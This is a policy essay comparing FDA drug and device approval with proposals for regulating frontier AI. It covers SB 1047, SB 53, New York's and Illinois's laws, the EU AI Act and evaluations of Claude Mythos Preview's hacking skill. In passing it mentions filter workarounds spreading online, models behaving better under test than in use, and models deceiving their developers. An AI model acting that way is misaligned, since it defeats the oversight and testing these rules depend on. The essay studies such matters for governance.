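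Before a trial, the company and the agency agree on what it will measure. Ideally this is something patients care about, such as survival, but survival takes years to observe, so the FDA often accepts a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour. Surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable assumption that fewer irregular beats meant fewer deaths. A large trial then found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. The virology test on Heron, the hypothetical model with the leaky filter, is also a surrogate, for the chance that somebody builds a weapon. Nobody could ethically run the trial that would show how closely the two are related.

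After the trials, the company submits all its data. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists review them, sometimes inspect the company's sites, and in hard cases consult a committee of outside experts. The agency aims to decide within ten months, or six for urgent drugs. It approves a drug for a named use, and the company must have provided, in the FDA's words, "substantial evidence of the drug's efficacy for the marketed indication". Doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the company may not promote it for them.

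The FDA can still change a drug's label or withdraw the drug after it goes on sale, but monitoring at this stage is much weaker. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Doctors rarely report a heart attack in an older patient as a possible side effect, because heart attacks are common anyway. Reports of AI incidents would miss harms in the same way, because a victim of fraud usually cannot tell whether a model helped the fraudster.

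### The shortcut for medical devices

Manufacturers constantly alter medical devices, and the FDA does not require new trials for every change. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need full approval based on clinical evidence. Most moderate-risk devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker has to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that only about 2% of medical software falls into Class III.

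This seems a sensible way to handle new versions of an AI model, but small differences add up because each device needs to resemble only an earlier one. Researchers call this "predicate creep". If an AI regulator accepted any version of Heron that gave dangerous help at most 5% more often than the version before, the rate could rise by 63% over ten new versions (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). DePuy's metal-on-metal ASR hip implant reached American patients through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial. The company recalled it in 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one. An AI regulator could avoid predicate creep by comparing every version with the last one that went through full testing.

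### From algorithms to foundation models

Andrew Tutt, a government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, made an early case for an AI version of the FDA in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He was thinking of self-driving cars and software that assists in surgery. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by complexity, set standards for them and require the most dangerous ones to be approved before sale. A developer would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that it had taken satisfactory measures against misuse. Tutt argued that algorithms need such an agency more than most products do because buyers cannot judge them, courts will struggle to trace who is responsible for the harm, and some of the harm will be grave.

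Tutt answered the objection that it was too soon by saying that the technology moves so fast that "too soon" could become "too late" almost immediately. He also argued that the FDA gained its powers only after people had died, and that Congress could learn from that history and act first. This is a good argument for preparing early, but it assumes that the drug laws did more good than harm. He cites the agency's popularity and its many foreign imitators, neither of which proves that they did.

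The Ada Lovelace Institute applied the idea to foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Its researchers interviewed 20 experts and compared these models with Class III devices. They concluded that foundation models are at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. They based their conclusion about danger on expert opinion and published warnings, not on measured harm.

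Their most useful idea is that a regulator should step in after a risk has become identifiable but before it can spread. For drugs this point is easy to find, because trials reveal the risk before sale spreads it. But a model's ability to write code for fraudulent emails may arise in training and can then spread through a leak of the weights, a public chatbot or another company's product, so the institute wanted several checks. Developers would notify the regulator of large training runs and would need approval, with a third-party audit, before putting a foundation model on the market. Agencies that already oversee a field such as medicine would then approve high-risk uses.

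Such a regulator would be expensive. The FDA has about 18,000 staff and a budget of around $8 billion, roughly half of it from company fees. The institute recommended funding at least comparable to that of aviation or nuclear regulators. Britain's aviation regulator has more than 1,000 staff.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) came out of a workshop of drug and AI specialists at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry. It neither endorses nor rejects a new agency. Its main lesson is that requiring approval forces companies to produce knowledge about their products. Before the FDA could refuse a drug, companies had little reason to find out how their products worked, and many preferred not to know. Once they needed evidence to sell a drug, they paid for the research, and a field of expertise grew up around it.

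Approval has a substantial advantage over disclosure because the agency can insist on the test it needs for its decision. A disclosure law such as California's SB 53 makes a developer publish the results of tests it chose itself. The AI Now Institute draws the same contrast with red-teaming, in which people hired or chosen by the developer attack a model to find its weaknesses. Developers usually define the method and the measure of success, and nobody has to show that the product works. Fines are also a weaker incentive than approval, because large technology companies can budget for them, whereas a drug without approval earns nothing.

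The group also pointed out that doctors and insurers provide a second safeguard, since they can decline to prescribe or pay for an approved drug they distrust. AI has few such safeguards. The person an AI system affects, such as a job applicant, often did not choose the system and may not know about it.

### Carpenter and Ezell on the poor fit

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who wrote the history of the FDA, and his colleague Carson Ezell thought that most people who called for an "FDA for AI" were using a vague metaphor. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they define approval regulation by two linked elements. The regulator requires a company to run tests before taking a step such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether the company may take that step. This definition excludes both compulsory testing without a veto and permits that depend only on filling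 in a form.

The two elements reinforce each other. Regulators usually demand stronger evidence than companies would demand of themselves, so companies test more. Companies also have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because new drugs under patent earn more than old ones and the next drug will need approval. This incentive should be at least as strong in AI, where a developer's income depends heavily on its latest models.

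Several conditions make approval regulation workable for drugs. The regulator can identify the product and who is responsible for it, knows which harms to look for and how to measure them, and can see that tests are taking place. Developing and selling a drug in secret is difficult, partly because insurers will not pay for unknown medicines. Carpenter and Ezell found frontier AI weak on most of these conditions.

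*AI products are hard to define.* Every pill of an approved drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients. A developer or customer can alter an AI model by training it further, or change what it can do by connecting it to other software. Carpenter (2024) noted in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that drawing the line between an old product and a new one causes problems wherever the regulator puts it. A narrow definition of a new product lets dangerous models escape review, while a broad one gives reviewers so many applications that they miss dangers in the models they do examine. Failed products are also a bigger problem in AI, because a thief could use a rejected model, whereas a rejected drug sits harmlessly on a shelf. This is another argument for requiring approval before training.

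*Nobody knows the full range of harms from frontier models.* Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, how to detect this in the blood and what tends to follow. Carpenter uses a model from insurance to show what such knowledge makes possible. In this model, the expected total harm over a period is the expected number of bad events multiplied by the average harm from each. If, hypothetically, a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 50,000 each year and a million people take it, the regulator can expect 20 cases a year and weigh them against the benefit. For a frontier model, the regulator doesn't know how many bad events to expect or how much harm each would do, and may not have thought of that kind of event at all.

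Economists distinguish two degrees of this ignorance. In the milder one, which Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. In the deeper one, they cannot list all the outcomes. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to regulators' stress tests of banks. Before 2008, those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices because nobody had imagined one. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

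If a harm strikes each patient in a drug trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no case among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients and no cases therefore gives 95% confidence that the harm affects fewer than about one in 1,000. To rule out a harm in one use out of ten million, a tester would need 30 million results without harm. A computer can send an AI model that many requests, but they would have to be a fair sample of what users will ask, and an attacker deliberately searches for the one request that works.

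AI failures can spread from one user to others, whereas one patient's liver failure does not make another's more likely. When someone posts a way round Heron's filter online, every user has access to it within hours. The failures can also cross borders. A country can keep an unapproved pill out of most of its pharmacies, but it has little protection against a model released by a company in a country with laxer rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs.

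They worry about enforcement as much as about the tests. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce oversees AI developers. Even the FDA struggles with enforcement once it has approved a drug and given up its veto. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later. However, large training runs are hard to hide, and their cost limits the number of developers, which makes supervision easier. Cheaper training methods could change this.

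Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for frontier AI. They suggest that governments start with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learn from them while researchers improve and standardise the tests. American drug regulation developed in this way, from a 1906 law that gave regulators no power to block a drug to the requirement for controlled trials in 1962. European regulators used to ask for less evidence than the FDA, but they moved towards the American standard rather than weakening it.

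Tutt looked at the same history and wanted to skip the gradual build-up of regulation. Congress could not have done that for drugs in 1906, because the modern controlled trial did not yet exist. If AI testing is at a similar stage, a strict approval law would demand evidence that no developer can produce, and the agency would have to refuse every system or accept weak evidence. But the gradual approach works only if society can survive the mistakes made along the way, and Carpenter and Ezell admit that the most severe AI risks may not allow a second attempt.

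### No single use and a short life

A drug company tells the FDA what its drug is for, but Heron's developer could not, because its customers will use the model to write contracts, tutor children and debug software. The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA methods suit finished applications, such as a program that reads X-rays, much better than the general models they are built on. For general models, it would look to financial regulation, which tries to protect a whole system from failures that spread.

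Drugs differ less from AI here than the objection implies. About one in five prescriptions in American doctors' offices is for a use that the FDA never approved. Phase 1 trials test for harm before anyone has shown a benefit, much as capability evaluations test for specific dangers regardless of the customer's intended use. An agency could require evidence that Heron does not help novices make a pathogen, without assessing its other uses. But a doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, while people usually use Heron without any such intermediary.

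Testing only for danger would also leave out the benefits, which the FDA weighs against the risks. The agency approves highly toxic cancer drugs because the disease is worse. The AI Now Institute wants AI developers to prove benefits as well, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a risk is worth taking. That seems right for a system that screens job applicants. For help with biological weapons, a fixed limit would be simpler, because a regulator wouldn't have to put a value on everything a general-purpose model can do.

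Speed is a more practical difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo that November and GPT-4o in May 2024, whereas a single phase 3 trial can take four years. A review at that pace would approve only obsolete models. However, drug trials are slow mainly because researchers have to recruit patients and wait for results, while a laboratory can test a model in days or weeks. For updates, the Ada Lovelace Institute describes a medical device rule that lets a maker agree with the FDA in advance on changes that won't need a new approval.

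Fast tests find only the dangers that testers are looking for, though, while the slow part of a drug trial exposes unexpected ones. A developer could imitate the trial phases by giving a new model first to a hundred vetted users and then to several thousand, with close monitoring at each stage. The institute suggests similar controlled tests under real-world conditions. Releasing a model in phases would add weeks or months, and it would work only if the model's weights stayed secure in the meantime.

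The institute also accepts that approval favours large companies, because a drug trial with several phases can cost tens of millions of dollars. This matters less for frontier models, which are already expensive to train. Altman has put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. It would matter a great deal if the rule also covered the small companies that adapt existing models.

### Two ways to be wrong

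An approval agency can let a dangerous product through or hold back a safe one. A stricter test reduces the first error and increases the second. In a hypothetical example, developers submit 200 models, ten of which are dangerous. The agency can choose between a lenient test, which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and a strict test, which catches 90% and wrongly fails 30%.

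| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 8 | 9 |
| Dangerous models released | 2 | 1 |
| Safe models held back | 19 | 57 |

Even with the lenient test, 19 of the 27 models that fail are safe, because safe models are much more common. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let *L* be the average harm from releasing a dangerous model and *C* the average loss from holding back a safe one. Ignoring the expense of testing, the lenient test is better than no test if 8*L* is greater than 19*C*, or if *L* is more than about 2.4 times *C*. The strict test stops one more dangerous model and holds back 38 more safe ones, so it is better than the lenient test only if *L* is more than 38 times *C*.

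The share of dangerous models matters just as much. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the lenient test would hold back about 125 safe models for each dangerous one it stopped. Much of the disagreement over approval for AI comes from different guesses about these quantities. People who fear a pandemic will put *L* at thousands of times *C* and want the strict test, while those who think that dangerous models are very rare, or that *L* is modest, will focus mostly on the 57.

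The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. If Heron's developer can repair the filter and pass a month later, *C* is the harm from a month's delay. A mistaken release may be permanent, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

Drug regulators face the same trade-off, and their usual standard ignores differences in the stakes. They typically accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug looks effective in a trial. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the thresholds that would minimise total harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times as permissive as the standard. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the standard was too lax. An AI agency that used one pass mark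 for every danger would likewise be too strict about some and too lax about others.

Agencies also have a reason to lean towards caution. When an approved drug kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but people who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it could have saved them.

### What delay has cost

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced about 40 new active ingredients a year before the law and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the growth of the drug market to predict how many they would have introduced without the law, and attributed nearly all of the drop to it.

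He then checked whether the law had benefited patients by keeping useless drugs off the market. If it had, drugs from before 1962 should have lost more customers over time than later ones, as doctors found out which ones did not work. He saw little sign of this. He concluded that, on balance, the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared new drugs in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found 77 available only in Britain and 21 available only in the United States. This gap became known as the drug lag. Wardell also estimated that one British heart drug, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol was later found to damage patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. But later trials showed that related drugs prolong life after a heart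 attack, so people probably died because that whole group of drugs was delayed.

Peltzman's critics attacked both halves of his calculation. The number of new drugs had begun to fall around 1960, before the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. Regulation was therefore probably one of several causes. On the benefit side, outside experts reviewed the drugs the FDA had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had kept prescribing many of these for years, which undermines Peltzman's assumption that doctors would find out for themselves which drugs didn't work.

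The drug lag later closed without a repeal of the 1962 standard. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to fund more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Downing and colleagues (2012) compared drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 and found a median review time of 322 days at the FDA and 366 at its European counterpart. Of the drugs available in both places, 64% became available in the US first.

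Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on an extreme assumption, they estimated that drugs the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew had caused the loss of about 56,000 years of life. Deadlines may also have made some approvals less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons, although the FDA disputed their data.

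These studies support the claim that slow drug approval leads to deaths, and they suggest that understaffed review causes much of the harm. For AI, that makes an agency's budget almost as important as its powers. But the largest losses in Peltzman's figures came from drugs that companies never developed because proving effectiveness cost too much. Most proposals for frontier models would require only evidence of safety, so his figures do not carry over directly. A pause on Heron would also leave existing models in use, so people would lose only what Heron can do that those models cannot, for as long as the pause lasts. That loss could still be large if Heron were much better at, say, medical research.

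### The opponents in 2026

Libertarian writers rejected the FDA comparison as soon as it became popular. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, called it "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". In May 2026 the White House took an interest in approval before release, but the testing it set up in June is voluntary.

By then OpenAI was among the opponents of approval, although its chief executive had asked the Senate to require licences three years earlier. Its June 2026 blueprint would make testing by CAISI compulsory but let the developer decide whether to release each model. TechNet complained that the Illinois audit law relies on subjective judgements by private auditors. That objection would apply with more force to an official who had to decide whether Heron is safe, because an auditor mostly checks whether a company did what it had promised.

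Under OpenAI's plan, as under the 1938 drug law, a product can be released if the agency doesn't object. But the 1938 law at least let the FDA object and keep a drug off the market. Anthropic's framework would let an agency act against a model after a bad outside review, which is closer to the FDA's 1938 powers, but neither company has asked for the powers the FDA gained in 1962.

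## 2024 and 2025: companies resist binding rules and accept disclosure

Carpenter and Ezell advised governments to start with light rules for AI and learn from them. American states did this only after California had tried something stricter. In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

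### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. If Heron, the hypothetical model with the leaky filter, had been one of them, then before training it the developer would have had to protect the weights against theft, build the means to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to include tests for "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage.

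The central clause prohibited a developer from releasing the model, or using it internally for anything except training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such a harm. A developer that kept a dangerous Heron off the market could not lawfully have used it for its own research.

Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing anyone's approval. It would have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of first use or release, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. If the Attorney General thought Heron's filter too weak, he could have asked a judge to stop the release. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations, but only where a violation had done harm or posed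 an imminent threat.

SB 1047 set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" risk. A court would have considered, among other things, whether a developer's protocol was worse than its competitors' protocols, so a careless industry would have faced a lower standard. Still, CSIS reports that, in experts' view, even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome in 2024.

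### Opposition and conditional support

Much of the technology industry fought the bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that it would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead, and ThePrint reported that Google and Meta sent Wiener their concerns. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). Some members of Wiener's own party also objected. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that amendments in August had improved the bill, but still saw substantial problems with its basic design.

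OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI safety bill outright in a letter of 21 August. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that biological and nuclear risks are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, since Kwon objected to California enforcing safety protocols but not to what the protocols had to contain.

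The federal measures that Kwon praised were voluntary commitments and bills to support research and the government's testing institute. None would have let an authority stop a release, and he did not repeat Altman's 2023 call for licences. Waiting for federal action meant having no binding rules for the time being.

Anthropic agreed that federal rules would be better in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Its view of SB 1047 changed within a month. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told a committee of the State Assembly that it did not support the bill as written, but would if legislators made all the changes it asked for. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state could sue a company over poor precautions before any harm occurred.

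Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what went into it. Before a catastrophe, the state would mostly enforce honesty about the protocol, and could otherwise step in only against an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer whose poor protocol had contributed would share the liability, even if a terrorist had carried out the attack. Anthropic argued that courts would not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's plans, because the manufacturer cannot prevent them, but that a developer can train a model to refuse to help. It also asked legislators to drop a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

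Legislators weakened the bill by dropping the division and narrowing the state's power to sue, but kept the audits, the 72-hour deadline and the court orders. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). On the day OpenAI wrote to oppose the bill, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Amodei, who signed Anthropic's letter, called compliance feasible for companies like his but did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

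### The veto

Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. These objections call for opposite changes to the law's scope. The computing threshold can hardly have been decisive, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also starts at 10²⁶ operations.

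Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument, since he thought a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress failed to act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he first wanted more evidence about what AI systems could do. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a California State Senate press release.

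### The case for disclosure first

Amodei made most of the argument for starting with disclosure in an August 2024 letter, and he retold it in a June 2026 essay. In 2024 he thought AI was advancing fast enough to need regulation soon, but that methods for reducing the danger were changing just as fast and looked more like open research problems than established practice. A law that prescribed particular methods could have tied companies to ones that did not work. Disclosure would let the public see what companies tested and what went wrong, and legislators could use that evidence to write narrower laws once the risks were clearer.

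In the essay, Amodei connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He also draws on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, minor matters would probably take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks would be missing from the list, and that Anthropic has seen this happen several times.

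Amodei's 95% figure is only an illustration, and he gives no examples. Anthropic was more positive in its July 2024 letter. It said the first product launch under the policy had exposed many ambiguities, but it still called the policy effective and the burden reasonable. The lesson is also narrower than Amodei suggests, because it counts against detailed checklists, and SB 1047 let developers write their own protocols and held them to a general standard of reasonable care.

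The usual objection to disclosure is that it delays action until people have been hurt. The California State Assembly committee that analysed SB 53 in July 2025 acknowledged that waiting for evidence may leave society unprepared. Disclosure can avoid this only if warning signs appear before the harm, companies report them, and legislators respond quickly. There was little time for that by Anthropic's own forecast, since in an August 2024 letter it expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years. California's first public summary of incident reports is due in January 2027, nearly two and a half years after that letter.

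In 2024, Anthropic warned Newsom that if the law required only disclosure, companies could adopt very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted "harder incentives", such as stricter liability. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm before any evidence reaches legislators, but it is a weak deterrent against a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

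Amodei leaves this out of his retelling and calls transparency the right approach for its time. Elsewhere in the essay he says that measures such as disclosure laws were "not enough", but had felt like all that was possible. So he gives two reasons for starting with disclosure: nobody knew enough to write better rules, and such rules could not have passed. The second probably fits the 2024 letters better, because Anthropic had a stronger rule to propose in them.

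The letters are also evidence on whether the company later reversed itself. In August 2024 Amodei wrote that prescriptive rules, which he said often work in mature industries such as aerospace, might suit AI in as little as two to three years. He asked for rules on the aviation model a little less than two years later, so he had signaled the change in advance. But in 2024 he was waiting for established best practices, and in 2026 he argued mainly that the risks had become undeniable, which can be true even if the tests for them are still immature.

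### OpenAI asks for a single national rule

OpenAI moved further from its 2023 position. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman asked for regulation that would not slow companies down and said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. This does not strictly contradict his 2023 call for licences, which he meant for models stronger than those then on sale, but his support for outside review shrank while the models became more capable.

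The company still preferred federal law. In March 2025 it suggested to the White House that developers who cooperated voluntarily with a federal office should get relief from state AI laws. In August it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Code of Practice or a federal testing agreement.

By 2026 OpenAI had endorsed nearly identical state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This position is consistent with its 2024 complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but the laws it now accepted were also much weaker than SB 1047.

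### What the new laws require

SB 53 mostly holds a company to its own published framework. It closely resembles Anthropic's counter-proposal of July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for most incident reports. It omits the new liability rule that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, although ordinary liability law still applies. Anthropic still endorsed the bill and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That phrase describes the first versions of SB 1047 better than the final one, which left the details of the safety protocol to the company, as Anthropic had told Newsom.

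Besides public releases, the text in the AGORA collection requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public cannot see these summaries, which are due every three months, though a developer may propose a different schedule. The law also protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to have to publish a framework.

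New York began with a stricter bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier drafts also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final law does neither.

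The New York State Senate's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. It mostly copies SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules and that the developers pay for. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names its main owners and contacts. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement does not have to cover whether the model is safe.

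Illinois went a step further in July 2026 with the yearly audits in SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported, as Capitol News Illinois reported. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version, would give auditors access to unredacted documents and bar the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. The developer would choose and pay the auditor but could not tie the fee to the result, and would have to publish a redacted report. The audit goes beyond disclosure because an outsider checks the company's account, though the auditor need not test the model.

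The European Union's AI Act requires more. According to CSIS, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office can also add a smaller model that it considers dangerous, which answers Newsom's first objection. The Code of Practice of July 2025 describes these duties in more detail. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Signatories commit to outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Industry thought this went beyond the Act, but the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who led part of the drafting, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

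The Act also lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can impose fines from August 2026. None of the three American state laws includes a power to stop a model.

| Rules | Outside examination | Power to stop a model on safety grounds | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yearly audit of compliance | Yes, through a court | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
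| California SB 53 | None required | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code | Evaluation under the voluntary Code, with exceptions | Yes, by the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

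Europe's rules have a lower compute threshold than the American ones and seem to cover several times as many models. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10²⁶ operations and about 15 more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These are outsiders' estimates and may well miss recent models.

### What disclosure has revealed, and what it could not prevent

Published safety policies have let outsiders compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Another group graded developers on the safety commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, giving Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. Most of this evidence comes from documents that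 companies published voluntarily before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. When a company scores poorly, graders who rely on published documents cannot always tell whether it tests too little or reports too little.

The public has learned nothing from the state incident reports so far, because the individual reports are confidential. California's first summary is due in January 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

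The reports will also omit some of the most useful warnings. If thieves copied Heron's weights, SB 53 would not require a report until the theft had caused a death or injury. SB 1047 would have required one within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and the European Code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Three of the four kinds of incident that SB 53 covers must be reported only after harm has occurred. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A law meant to collect early evidence should cover near misses, as aviation authorities do.

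In 2026 Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough, and his main evidence was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic decided to restrict access to the model, but no California official could have prevented a general release that Anthropic's own framework allowed.

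## January to June 2026: a model skilled at hacking and two company proposals

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It considered the model so good at breaking into software that it gave access only to organisations that could use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage.

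### What the tests measured

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker might be able to use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

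They also ran both models on open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got as high as the third step, once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, where an attacker controls what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

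This is more direct evidence than the virology test on Heron, the hypothetical model with the leaky filter, because a tester can run an exploit and see whether it works. Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview for hacking. The skill came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, so a developer can't assume a model lacks a dangerous ability just because nobody tried to teach it.

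Anthropic made these measurements of its own product, and outsiders could not check most of them. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched in April, so publishing the details would have helped attackers.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given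 it access, and that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against good defences.

The institute later received a newer version of the same model. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the simulated attack in six of ten attempts and, in three of ten, completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. A regulator that had tested only the first version would have underestimated the second. The institute was also running out of hard tasks, as Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in its standard set every time. Once every new model gets full marks on a test, a regulator can no longer use it to determine which of them is more dangerous.

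### How far ahead was it?

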